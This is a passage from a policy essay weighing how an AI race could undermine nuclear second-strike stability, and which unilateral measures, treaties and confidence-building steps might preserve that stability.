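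Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence does not need a precise line. American generals have never specified which cyberattack would provoke a nuclear response, and no rival has brought down the American power grid. Ambiguity works there because anyone attacking a power grid knows it is a hostile act. But a laboratory that gradually hands over its research to AI may not see this as hostile, and its government may not know how far the work has gone.

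Mazarr questions whether there will be a danger point. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small advances, earlier in some fields than in others, so no single moment would give one country the chance to dominate. On his reading, most Chinese experts also see the competition as gradual. This view is reassuring if it is right, but it could be wrong, most obviously if recursive AI research makes progress sudden.

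### Whether sabotage would work and stay limited

Critics and defenders of MAIM disagree about how many targets an attacker would have to hit. Mazarr writes that neither the United States nor China could strike hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the most advanced projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres that are too large and too hot to bury easily, and that the supply chains for the best chips are fragile. Both could be right, because a state may have hundreds of relevant sites but only a few that could support a bid for superintelligence, at least until it learns to spread the work among smaller ones.

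The threat of sabotage might not deter a state from continuing a project, even if the sabotage would probably succeed. Rehman and colleagues observe that a state loses about as much by halting a project as by having it sabotaged, because it loses the project either way. Suppose the project would be worth 100, finishing it would cost another 10, and a rival has an 80 per cent chance of stopping it. Continuing then has an expected value of 0.2 × 100 − 10, or 10, while giving up is worth nothing, so the state continues.

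Hendrycks and Khoja accept that some states might carry on regardless, but think MAIM would still be useful. Such a state would have to spend money protecting its project, or might choose less alarming research methods. If it pressed on after several warnings, its rivals would know its intentions. These benefits are real, but slowing a determined state and learning about it achieves much less than deterring it.

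Sabotage severe enough to do great damage of its own might also start a war. Wildeford and Delaney note that the US said in its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. A missile strike on American soil would be even more provocative. Delaney suggests that a state could escalate gradually, beginning with cyberattacks and minor sabotage, to give the other side time to negotiate. But the leading state could use that time to strengthen its defences against minor sabotage, leaving its rival to choose between giving up and doing something more violent. For this reason, Delaney says, supporters of MAIM might want to keep cybersecurity at AI projects below the highest level. That would also make the models easier to steal.

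Hendrycks and Khoja complain that their critics blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create. They are partly right, since states would have a motive for sabotage even if no one had proposed MAIM. Covert cyberattacks on AI projects seem likely for that reason alone. MAIM's distinctive claim is that threats of sabotage would lead to restraint. But threats of attacks severe enough to stop a project would be hard to believe, and the milder attacks that states could credibly threaten would probably only delay it.

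### What game theory adds

Those who favour racing often treat the contest as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither did. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) oppose this view in *Against racing to AGI* and illustrate it with the following payoffs, with A's listed first in each pair.

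| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and nothing by holding back. Both therefore race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) call the contest a trust dilemma instead, because racing raises the risk of war and of losing control of the AI. If those dangers reduce the value of racing alone from 4 to 2.5 and of racing together from 2 to 1, each side prefers to hold back, provided it is at least two-thirds sure that the other will too.

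*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper by Philip Root (2026), uses game theory to model sabotage between the United States and China. In Root's first model, the two countries play once. Economic growth is highest if both cooperate, but the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and in equilibrium each sabotages the other. This outcome is worse than supporters of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) hope for, because the sabotage happens and does not produce restraint. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that might come with AGI, repeated rounds of play, and preemptive strikes, and finds that each strengthens the incentive to compete and makes the contest less stable.

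Repetition usually makes cooperation easier, but not if the first player to defect wins a lasting advantage. With the payoffs in the table, suppose that both players hold back until one defects, and that both race from then on. Defecting gains a player one point immediately and loses it one point in every later round, so holding back is the better policy if the player values the next round at least half as much as the present one. But if the first defector gets 4 in every round, the other side cannot punish it, and no amount of patience makes holding back worthwhile. A wonder weapon that ended a rival's ability to retaliate would give the first defector this kind of advantage.

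Root also finds that shared dangers, such as misuse of AI or loss of control over it, could create conditions for cooperation on nonproliferation as they accumulate. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. In its model of a nuclear standoff, each side is more reluctant to strike first when war would be more destructive, but in its model of an AGI race, the size of the possible catastrophe makes no difference.

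To see why in a simplified version, suppose AGI has a chance r of causing a catastrophe, with a loss of D for everyone, and otherwise brings its owner a benefit of V. The expected value of racing is (1 − r)V − rD. If the rival is certain to build equally dangerous AGI anyway, a state that waits gains nothing and still faces the same expected loss, rD, so racing looks better however large D is.

This depends on the state being certain that waiting achieves nothing. If r is 10 per cent, V is 10 and D is 1,000, a state should race only if it is more than 91 per cent sure that its rival would go ahead regardless. The numbers are arbitrary, but they show that the disagreement is over how likely the rival is to do so. Shared danger can restrain a state only if it thinks its own restraint might influence its rival.

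### The Two Moonshots exercise

Game-theory models with two rational players leave out the officials who would have to interpret the evidence and advise a president. RAND has studied this part of the decision through a series of exercises called Day After AGI, in which participants play members of the committee of senior officials that advises the president on national security. RAND's Rich Girven says the exercises are meant to prepare for such decisions rather than predict them.

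*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of one scenario, Two Moonshots. In the first turn, participants learned from US intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company asked for direct government support after crossing a performance threshold that it said amounted to AGI. A facilitator played the national security adviser, and the participants discussed options prepared by their staffs and recommended a course of action to the president.

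Participants often recommended investing more capital in American AI and relaxing energy regulations, and also proposed giving companies access to sensitive or even classified data. They wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether a claim to have reached AGI was true and whether being first would bring a lasting advantage. They had to advise the president without that ability. A real government might similarly have to decide on sabotage before it knew how far its rival had progressed.

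Participants who worried most about falling behind China wanted to hinder Chinese progress or speed up American work. Those who worried more about AI's dangers to humanity were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China. Participants took options that might help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous more or less seriously depending on what they thought the first country with AGI would gain. Those who expected a first-mover advantage favoured a more aggressive response, faster than the government's normal procedures would allow.

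## Measures proposed to preserve stability

Proposals for protecting nuclear rivals from each other's first strikes range from digging deeper shelters to banning some uses of AI. Useful criteria for comparing them are whether a measure reduces the advantage of striking first, whether others can verify it, whether the leading state would accept it, and whether it creates new dangers. Measures that a threatened state can take alone do best overall, mainly because they don't need anyone else's consent. Agreements could achieve more, but the leading state has the least reason to sign the most important ones.

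### Protecting forces without an agreement

A state that fears a disarming strike can make its own forces harder to destroy. This measure depends little on verification, although a rival that can see some of the improvement will be less tempted to attack. The leading state cannot prevent this and can only spend more to overcome the new protection.

| Measure | Effect on the advantage of going first | New dangers |
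|---|---|---|
| More missile submarines at sea | Keeps more weapons where a search would take months | High cost; accurate warheads on the new submarines may threaten the rival's silos |
| More mobile launchers, dispersed routinely | Leaves fewer weapons exposed in garrison | Accidents, theft and weaker central control |
| Harder silos and aircraft shelters | Forces the attacker to use more or larger weapons | Leaders may trust fixed targets for too long |
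| Decoys | Multiply the apparent targets | Make it harder to count weapons under a treaty |
| Drone defences at bases | Make a cheap surprise raid less likely to succeed | Guards may shoot down harmless aircraft |
| Robust NC3 | Lets leaders wait until they know what has happened | New digital links give cyberattackers more to aim at |

Changing how existing forces operate can protect a country's ability to retaliate as much as adding a new weapon. Suppose a country has four missile submarines, keeps one at sea, and would lose the three in port. An attacker with a 20 per cent chance of finding the one at sea has a 20 per cent chance of preventing any retaliation. With two at sea, that chance falls to 4 per cent if the searches are independent. A secret breakthrough in tracking submarines would make both easier to find, so a mix of submarines, launchers and aircraft is safer than more of any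 one kind.

Robust nuclear command, control, and communications (NC3) makes it possible to ride out an attack. A country can risk absorbing an attack before responding only if someone with authority to order retaliation will survive, several separate links to the forces will still work, and the weapons do not need to be launched immediately. If leaders are confident of all three, a false alarm is much less dangerous, because they have no reason to act on it within minutes.

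The United States could go further and retire its silo-based missiles, the main reason for its launch-on-warning posture. It is hard to say whether this would reduce the advantage of striking first. A president would no longer have to choose between using the missiles and losing them. But an attacker, which must now plan to destroy about 400 of these missiles, could instead concentrate on two submarine bases, a few bomber bases and the submarines at sea. Conventional weapons are much better suited to attacking so few bases. Retiring the silos therefore makes sense only for a country whose submarines can hide, as American ones probably can.

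### Why larger arsenals are a mixed remedy

A state can also build more weapons so that more of them survive an attack. If an attacker could destroy 95 per cent of China's roughly 620 warheads, 31 would survive. Doubling the arsenal would raise that to 62, and so would better protection that cut the attacker's success to 90 per cent. But China could also use the extra warheads in a first strike, so its rivals would find them much more threatening than better protection.

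Suppose two states each want 100 warheads to survive an attack by the other, and each attacking warhead destroys k enemy warheads on average. A state facing N warheads needs 100 + kN of its own. If both follow this rule, each ends up with

100 / (1 − k).

With three states, each of which fears a joint attack by the other two, the figure is 100 / (1 − 2k).

| Warheads destroyed by each attacking warhead (k) | Each of two states needs | Each of three states needs |
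|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 111 | 125 |
| 0.4 | 167 | 500 |
| 0.5 | 200 | No limit |
| 0.8 | 500 | No limit |

Where the table shows no limit, every addition gives the other states a reason to add at least as much, so the arms race continues indefinitely. Better targeting raises k. Conventional weapons that can destroy silos add to the threat without appearing in any count of warheads. The model exaggerates the danger because it assumes that every state prepares for the worst and that every weapon is available for a first strike. But it shows that the kind of weapon matters. Warheads that are hard to hit and poor at hitting other warheads restore a state's ability to retaliate without forcing rivals to respond. Silo-based missiles with several warheads each don't restore that ability, and they do force rivals to respond.

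### The AGI Rideout strategy

The idea of surviving an attack can also apply to the AI industry. In a RAND paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that an all-out race to AGI is a serious danger to the United States if states expect the winner to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Their strategy is to make the US AI ecosystem more resilient and to develop ways of countering rivals' AI-enabled weapons as they appear, particularly those that could lead to aggression and escalation. It aims to avoid disaster during the race and keep future leaders' options open, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

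Frelinger and Mueller drew on the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry between the superpowers. Ride-out has a fairly direct parallel in the 1950s, when exposed bombers invited attack and the remedy was a force that could absorb a strike and still function. An attacker would likewise gain little by hitting part of a dispersed AI industry with spare capacity. The second part resembles how both superpowers responded to more accurate missiles with submarines and mobile launchers, which preserved their ability to retaliate without stopping the new technology.

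Mueller had described much of the first part a year earlier, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues. He recommended hardening and concealing AI facilities, having experts simulate attacks to find weak points, and improving the ability to identify who was behind a covert attack. These measures give a state little new power to attack, so they should alarm rivals less than most military preparations. He also advised that if its rival was already anxious, the leading state should not exaggerate how much AGI would increase its military power. This would require almost no resources, but companies seeking investment have strong reasons to exaggerate, and they are heard much more than the government is.

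According to *ANALYTICAL EVALUATION REPORT* (2026), a critical review on an anonymous blog, the strategy would create a Strategic AI Response Agency to develop countermeasures and a National Intelligence Center for AI to watch for new threats. It would also involve the Pentagon's existing Strategic Capabilities Office. The review also describes Frelinger and Mueller's case against a sprint to AGI. Such a sprint relies on five assumptions: the United States gets there first, the benefits come quickly, rivals do not attack in the meantime, the advantage lasts, and society copes. Even if each were independent and 80 per cent likely, the chance of all five holding would be only about a third.

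Rideout would clearly reduce the reward for attacking American AI projects. Its effect on nuclear forces depends on its second part, which would shorten the time a state takes to notice a new threat and adapt to it. In the earlier hypothetical of a secret advance in intelligence analysis, halving that time would cut the attacker's window from two and a half years to one year.

The reviewer considers the plan contradictory because Frelinger and Mueller doubt that states can tell when a rival is close to AGI, yet want an intelligence centre that would spot dangerous applications of AI in time. This criticism is only partly fair, since a constellation of interceptor satellites is much easier to recognise than software approaching AGI, although a better way of analysing old photographs is not. Two of the reviewer's other objections are more serious. Countermeasures could always arrive too late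 if AI began to improve itself very quickly. It is also hard to accept that Rideout is relatively cheap, because it involves dispersing an industry and building spare capacity, which private companies would resist.

Rideout also protects the side that needs it least if the United States keeps its lead in AI. The retaliatory forces most at risk would then belong to other states, and a more resilient American AI industry would not protect them. It might even make those states more fearful, because they would lose one way of stopping an American capability that threatened them, which is to sabotage it. Rideout would do more for nuclear stability if China and Russia had their own strategies for detecting new threats to their forces and adapting to them. Schelling's advice to buy the other partner a padlock implies that the United States should welcome such strategies.

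### The precedent of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union once agreed to limit a capability that threatened their ability to retaliate. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, they gave up nationwide missile defences and allowed themselves two sites each, with no more than 100 interceptors per site. They also banned interceptors based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. A 1974 protocol cut the number of sites to one each.

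The treaty kept both sides' defences far too small to stop the retaliation that would follow a first strike. But it did not reduce every incentive to strike first. Both sides kept adding accurate warheads, many of them by putting several on each missile, which made them better at destroying each other's silos.

Verification worked fairly well because the treaty covered large, visible objects. Each side relied on its own satellites and promised not to interfere with the other's. The treaty also required new early-warning radars to be on the edge of the country and face outward, so that neither side could secretly prepare a nationwide defence. In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia. Soviet leaders did not admit until 1989 that it violated the treaty, and they later dismantled it.

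The United States signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty when its defences worked poorly and the Soviet Union could easily overwhelm them. It withdrew in 2002, when it was by far the strongest military power and wanted protection against small arsenals such as North Korea's. A leading state seems willing to give up a race it doubts it can win, so a large AI lead could remove its motive for a treaty just when one would be most useful. Limits would be easier to negotiate while nobody knows who will benefit from them.

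A new treaty could not simply copy the old limit of a hundred interceptors. That many would make little difference to an attack by a thousand warheads. But if a first strike left China with 20 warheads and no decoys, and each interceptor had a 55 per cent chance of success, firing five at each warhead would let through an average of only 0.4 warheads in total. A limit that reassured Russia might therefore leave China exposed. To protect China, an agreement would have to restrict strikes and tracking as well as defences.

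Space-based interceptors are the obvious candidate for a ban. Inspectors could count the satellites, but they might need access before launch to tell which ones carried interceptors. A ban would stop a country from using them to build a defence large enough to support a disarming strike, but it would also leave the country open to small or accidental attacks that its other defences missed. The current American government is very unlikely to accept a ban, because such interceptors are central to Golden Dome.

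### Limits on tracking

A limit on sensors would address the problem earlier, by keeping submarines and launchers hard to find. The ABM Treaty's rules on radars are a partial model. States could restrict the number of radar satellites, or how often the satellites pass over a rival's launcher bases.

Satellites that threaten launchers would be hard to restrict because they also track storms, ships and troops, and private companies own many of them. The parties to a treaty could count satellites but could not easily tell what software did with their images. The United States would also be reluctant to give up sensors it wants to use against North Korea. Treaties depend on satellites for verification, so if nobody could see launchers, the launchers would be safer from disarming strikes, but nobody could verify how many there were.

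Agreements could allow occasional counts of mobile launchers while discouraging continuous tracking, even if they could not prevent all of it. There is a precedent for such counts in the START treaty of 1991, which let each side ask the other to display the mobile launchers at a base in the open so that satellites could count them. The launchers could then go back into hiding. A count taken on one day is enough to check compliance with a treaty but is of little use for hitting the launchers a month later.

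### Submarine sanctuaries

To create submarine sanctuaries, each side would agree to keep its attack submarines, patrol aircraft and tracking drones out of an area where the other's missile submarines patrol. Such proposals go back to the Cold War. Sanctuaries that both sides respected would greatly reduce the advantage of striking first and prevent a navy from sinking missile submarines by mistake in a conventional war.

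The host navy would have to do most of the verification by detecting intruders, and publicly accusing one might reveal how good the navy's sensors were. A sanctuary also narrows the area an attacker has to search. In Stefanick's example, two attack submarines needed about 63 days to cover their zone once, so they could cover a sanctuary a tenth of that size in about six. If one side cheated, the other's submarines could be worse off than if they had never agreed to stay in a sanctuary.

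Sanctuaries for missile submarines would also be hard to agree on politically. The United States would give up much more than it gained, because its attack submarines are the main threat to Russian and Chinese missile submarines, and its own missile submarines already hide well in the open ocean. A Chinese sanctuary in the South China Sea would also cover busy shipping routes and waters that several of China's neighbours claim, and Washington would probably see an agreement as accepting Chinese control of the area. Russia's Arctic waters raise fewer of these problems, and a limited promise not to follow missile submarines there in peacetime might be more realistic than a closed zone.

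### Pledges not to attack NC3

Nuclear powers could also promise not to attack one another's NC3 by cyberattack, jamming or conventional strikes. The 1972 promise not to interfere with verification satellites is a precedent. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, contained a similar promise, which lapsed with the treaty in 2026.

A pledge not to attack nuclear communications systems would be almost impossible to verify. No state can prove that it has not broken into a network, and an intruder who only wants to read data may use the same access as one who plans to destroy it. Because many satellites and communications centres also serve conventional forces, the pledge would have to identify the systems it covered, but a list of the most important ones would also be a list of targets. States could reduce this problem by moving nuclear communications onto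 separate systems before making the pledge. Separation would also make accidental attacks less likely, even if the pledge failed.

The pledge could still be useful because it would give conventional war planners a reason to avoid certain targets, and lawyers or allies a basis for objecting when planners chose those targets anyway. A government that discovered an intrusion would also have firmer grounds for treating it as a sign of hostile intent, although this could make blaming the wrong party more dangerous.

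The leading state might accept a pledge more readily than a limit on sensors, because it would be giving up an option that it cannot test and so should not trust. But the NC3 wargame suggested that leaders might not keep the pledge in a severe crisis. A pledge makes most sense as an addition to robust NC3, and it would be foolish for a state to disable its backup systems because its rival had signed one.

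### Notification and rules for incidents

Less ambitious measures are meant to prevent misunderstandings without changing what either side can do. Horowitz recommends confidence-building measures, which rivals developed during the Cold War to avoid a war that neither wanted. They include sharing information, admitting inspectors or observers, setting rules for military operations, and limiting readiness. Sixty countries have already endorsed a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI.

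One of Horowitz's proposals is an autonomous incidents agreement, modeled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which set rules and notification procedures for encounters between the American and Soviet navies. Horowitz thinks the 1972 agreement mildly reduced the risk of accidental conflict. The new agreement would encourage states to share information about deployed AI-enabled systems, making it easier to convince a rival that an incident was an accident.

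An agreed channel for explaining incidents could be useful at sea. If an underwater drone collided with a missile submarine, the submarine's government would want to know whether the drone was mapping the seabed, following the submarine or attacking it. An explanation from the drone's government might keep the other side from assuming an attack. But a government that had been tracking the submarine would have a strong reason to lie, and the other side could not tell from the outside how autonomous the drone was. Horowitz expects such an agreement to work best in peacetime.

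Notification could also reduce the risk of the early dispersal that Kent favoured, which an uninformed observer may mistake for preparations for an attack. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1988 to notify each other before launching long-range ballistic missiles. A similar notice before large dispersal exercises would let each side learn what the other's routine precautions looked like. The leading state would give up little by providing such notices, and each side could check them against its own observations. An attacker might use an announced exercise as cover, so neither side should rely on a notice alone to conclude that a movement is harmless.

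These measures would reduce the chance that a state acts on a mistaken fear of losing its ability to retaliate. None of them would make a missile or submarine harder to destroy, so they would not help if the fear were justified.

### Mutual restraint and resilience

Michael Mazarr, one of the critics of deterrence by sabotage, proposes a broader combination of restraint and protection. Mazarr calls it "Resilient Equilibrium", and it has four elements:

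- The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress, offer some transparency, and show restraint in using new AI-enabled capabilities.
- The United States would gather better intelligence on foreign AI programmes, and learn to recognise misuse and loss of control.
- It would keep investing in AI so as not to fall decisively behind.
- It would protect its AI industry and wider society by dispersing, hardening and defending important systems, building in redundancy, and preparing to operate after damage.

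Mazarr regards the last element as the most important. He wants to recreate what he considers the true source of peace in the Cold War, each side's certainty that the other could retaliate. He would extend the means of retaliation beyond nuclear weapons to a wide range of tools, so that no one could expect to escape the consequences of an attack made possible by superintelligence.

This is easier to reconcile with crisis stability than a standing threat of sabotage, because neither side has to strike first to be safe. Much of it also works even if the two sides don't trust each other. Mazarr accepts that promises alone would not remove the two countries' fears, and treats such promises as a foundation for further measures.

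The promises favour the leading state, which gives up little by agreeing not to attack a weaker AI programme, while a lagging state gives up one of its few ways of preventing the leader from pulling further ahead. China might reasonably ask for something in return, such as limits on missile defence. The elements can also conflict with each other. Close surveillance of a rival's data centres helps to show that the rival is keeping its promises, but it also provides information needed to attack the centres. Mueller similarly argues that no state can maximise both deterrence by protection and reassurance through vulnerability.

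If Mazarr is right that AI will advance gradually and that the danger of weapons that could disarm other nations is not so great, his proposal should be enough to preserve stability. If he is wrong, the restraint he asks for in using new capabilities would have to cover some specific ones, including tracking submarines and launchers, where the leading state would give up the most by holding back.

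### Arms control since New START

Any agreement of this kind would have little existing arms control to build on. New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, as counted under the treaty's rules. It expired in February 2026, leaving the two countries without a limit on strategic arms for the first time in decades. In *(Just Like) New START is Over*, a podcast recorded that week, Lewis and Stein (2026) discussed a reported informal understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months, but they saw little agreement on what a new deal might contain.

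According to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), President Trump turned down President Putin's offer to keep observing the treaty's main limits while the two sides worked out a replacement. Secretary of State Marco Rubio wanted a new era of arms control that included China. Talks had still not begun by the end of September. In *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, DeCamp (2026) quotes Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov as saying that such a complex matter would need very lengthy negotiations between experts.

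On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen. They reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they gave no timetable and announced no negotiations on arms reductions. China has consistently rejected three-way reductions because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. An analyst quoted by Cole (2026), in *Winners and Losers From Trump, Xi and Putin’s Summit*, considered China successful in avoiding a commitment to negotiating such reductions.

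Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, points out that the five permanent members of the UN Security Council have discussed nuclear matters since 2010 without tangible results on arms control. He proposes that all five freeze the size of their nuclear forces, particularly bombers and long-range missiles, and add no more warheads to existing delivery systems. He also wants the United States and Russia to resume sustained talks on a successor to New START.

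A freeze would stop states from building up their arsenals in response to one another. Satellites could verify much of it, although counting the warheads on a missile requires inspections. But a freeze on nuclear weapons alone could make nonnuclear attack a worse problem. If American sensors, cruise missiles and interceptors kept improving while China's arsenal stayed the same size, China's chance of being able to retaliate would fall every year. China would have reason to refuse unless the freeze let it replace vulnerable weapons with better-protected ones, or also covered missile defence. This imbalance is a large part of the reason arms control is harder than it was in 1972, when the superpowers had roughly comparable forces and could trade limits on similar weapons. An agreement now would have to trade limits on nuclear warheads for limits on nonnuclear means of destroying them.

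### Telling military AI from civilian AI

Negotiators might instead try to limit military AI directly. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, political scientists who contributed a chapter to Kreps and colleagues' volume, argue that AI lies in a "dead zone" for arms control. Their argument runs as follows:

- Civilian and military uses of AI look almost identical, so an inspector needs detailed access to tell them apart.
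- AI is becoming part of the whole economy and most of the armed forces, so detailed access would expose many other secrets.
- States therefore refuse inspections even when they would all benefit from restraint.

Unlike inspections of AI, inspections of a nuclear power station reveal little about a country's tanks or aircraft, so states could accept intrusive nuclear inspections. Vaynman and Volpe conclude that an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, would not work for general-purpose models.

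An alternative proposal, based on the precedent of rockets, is to keep AI-enabled weapons distinguishable from civilian products. In the 1960s the superpowers based space launchers and intercontinental missiles in much the same way. Later, the armed forces put missiles in hardened silos so that they would survive, while space agencies kept large liquid-fuelled rockets above ground. These choices made the two easy to tell apart, although governments had made them for other reasons.

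Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel", a group of leading states and companies that would set standards for military AI and supply the technology only to others that adopt them. Possible standards include verifiable digital marks in military systems, special hardware, and decision processes that people can inspect. Companies might join to win government contracts and avoid being shut out of markets. The nearest model is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their exports and impose stricter conditions on outsiders.

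The cartel would do little directly to protect retaliatory forces. A digital mark might show that a system was military without showing whether it searched for tanks or nuclear launchers. A state could also analyse commercial satellite images with an ordinary civilian model, which would carry no mark. The proposal is valuable mainly because it might keep some later agreements possible, for example on uncrewed submarines, by ensuring that weapons can be told apart from commercial products.

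Vaynman and Volpe also state that a cartel can work only if the first state to reach AGI does not gain an advantage massive enough to eliminate its adversaries, and if no member can keep a secret lead for long. Otherwise the reward for cheating would be too high. The cartel could therefore help to manage moderate advantages, but it would not be possible in the worst case, where AI makes a disarming strike feasible.

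### Slowing development and sharing protection

Slowing AI development would give threatened states more time to adapt. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who also wrote for Kreps and colleagues, warns that a state may feel compelled to strike first if it believes a rival is close to neutralising its deterrent. He favours common safety standards, verification and incentives to comply over unrestrained competition. Pimpale lists bilateral agreements on AI as a possible response to AI-enabled counterforce.

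The effect of a slowdown depends on whether it lengthens the time the attacker needs to build its weapons. In the earlier hypothetical case of very fast progress, lengthening that time from one year to three would shrink the attacker's window from two and a quarter years to three months. But a pause in training new models might not lengthen it if existing models could already design the satellites or search the images. Limits on building and deploying the weapons would be more relevant and easier to verify.

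A slowdown suits the leader only if it fears an accident or a war more than it values its lead. One side could also make progress in secret, leaving the side that complied with less time than it thought. Sarah Kreps argues for a faster and more open race because of a similar worry about long periods of uncertainty. Her proposal would be reassuring if openness showed that nobody was close to a disarming capability, but not if it showed that one side was.

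States could also share technology that protects without helping anyone to attack. Horowitz suggests looking for a modern equivalent of permissive action links, the coded locks that prevent unauthorised people from using a nuclear weapon. Methods for testing warning software or recognising false alarms might qualify. He admits that it is unclear how this would work technically, and that the United States would be especially cautious because of its concern about China's progress in AI.

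No government would install a rival's software in its warning system, because the software might contain a hidden flaw. Sharing general methods and test results is more plausible than sharing code. In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to create a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The two governments could begin such exchanges there.

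### What promises of human control leave out

The best-known agreement on AI and nuclear weapons dates from November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. Horowitz sees it as evidence that even these rivals share an interest in avoiding accidental war. Britain and France have made similar commitments, and an international commission on military AI has proposed legally binding limits on AI in nuclear command.

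The statement concerns who decides to fire a nuclear weapon, but a nonnuclear attack on retaliatory forces does not require the attacker to fire one. AI could find launchers in satellite images, discover flaws in a command network or design cheaper interceptors while people made every decision. A president could approve a conventional strike on Chinese missiles, using locations that an AI had supplied, without violating the agreement.

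The statement could affect how a threatened state responds because it discourages automatic retaliation. But Horowitz expects states that doubt their second-strike capability to be the least willing to accept this limit, because automatic launch is most valuable to a government that fears losing its leaders in the first minutes of a war. A state is therefore most likely to keep a promise of human control if its retaliatory forces are already secure.

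A newer understanding would also cover conventional strikes. After the Shenzhen summit, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). But neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Human involvement also need not slow an attack by much. If an officer took a minute to check each target, ten officers could approve a hundred targets in ten minutes. A launcher on the road could travel about 7 kilometres in that time, but a silo could not move.
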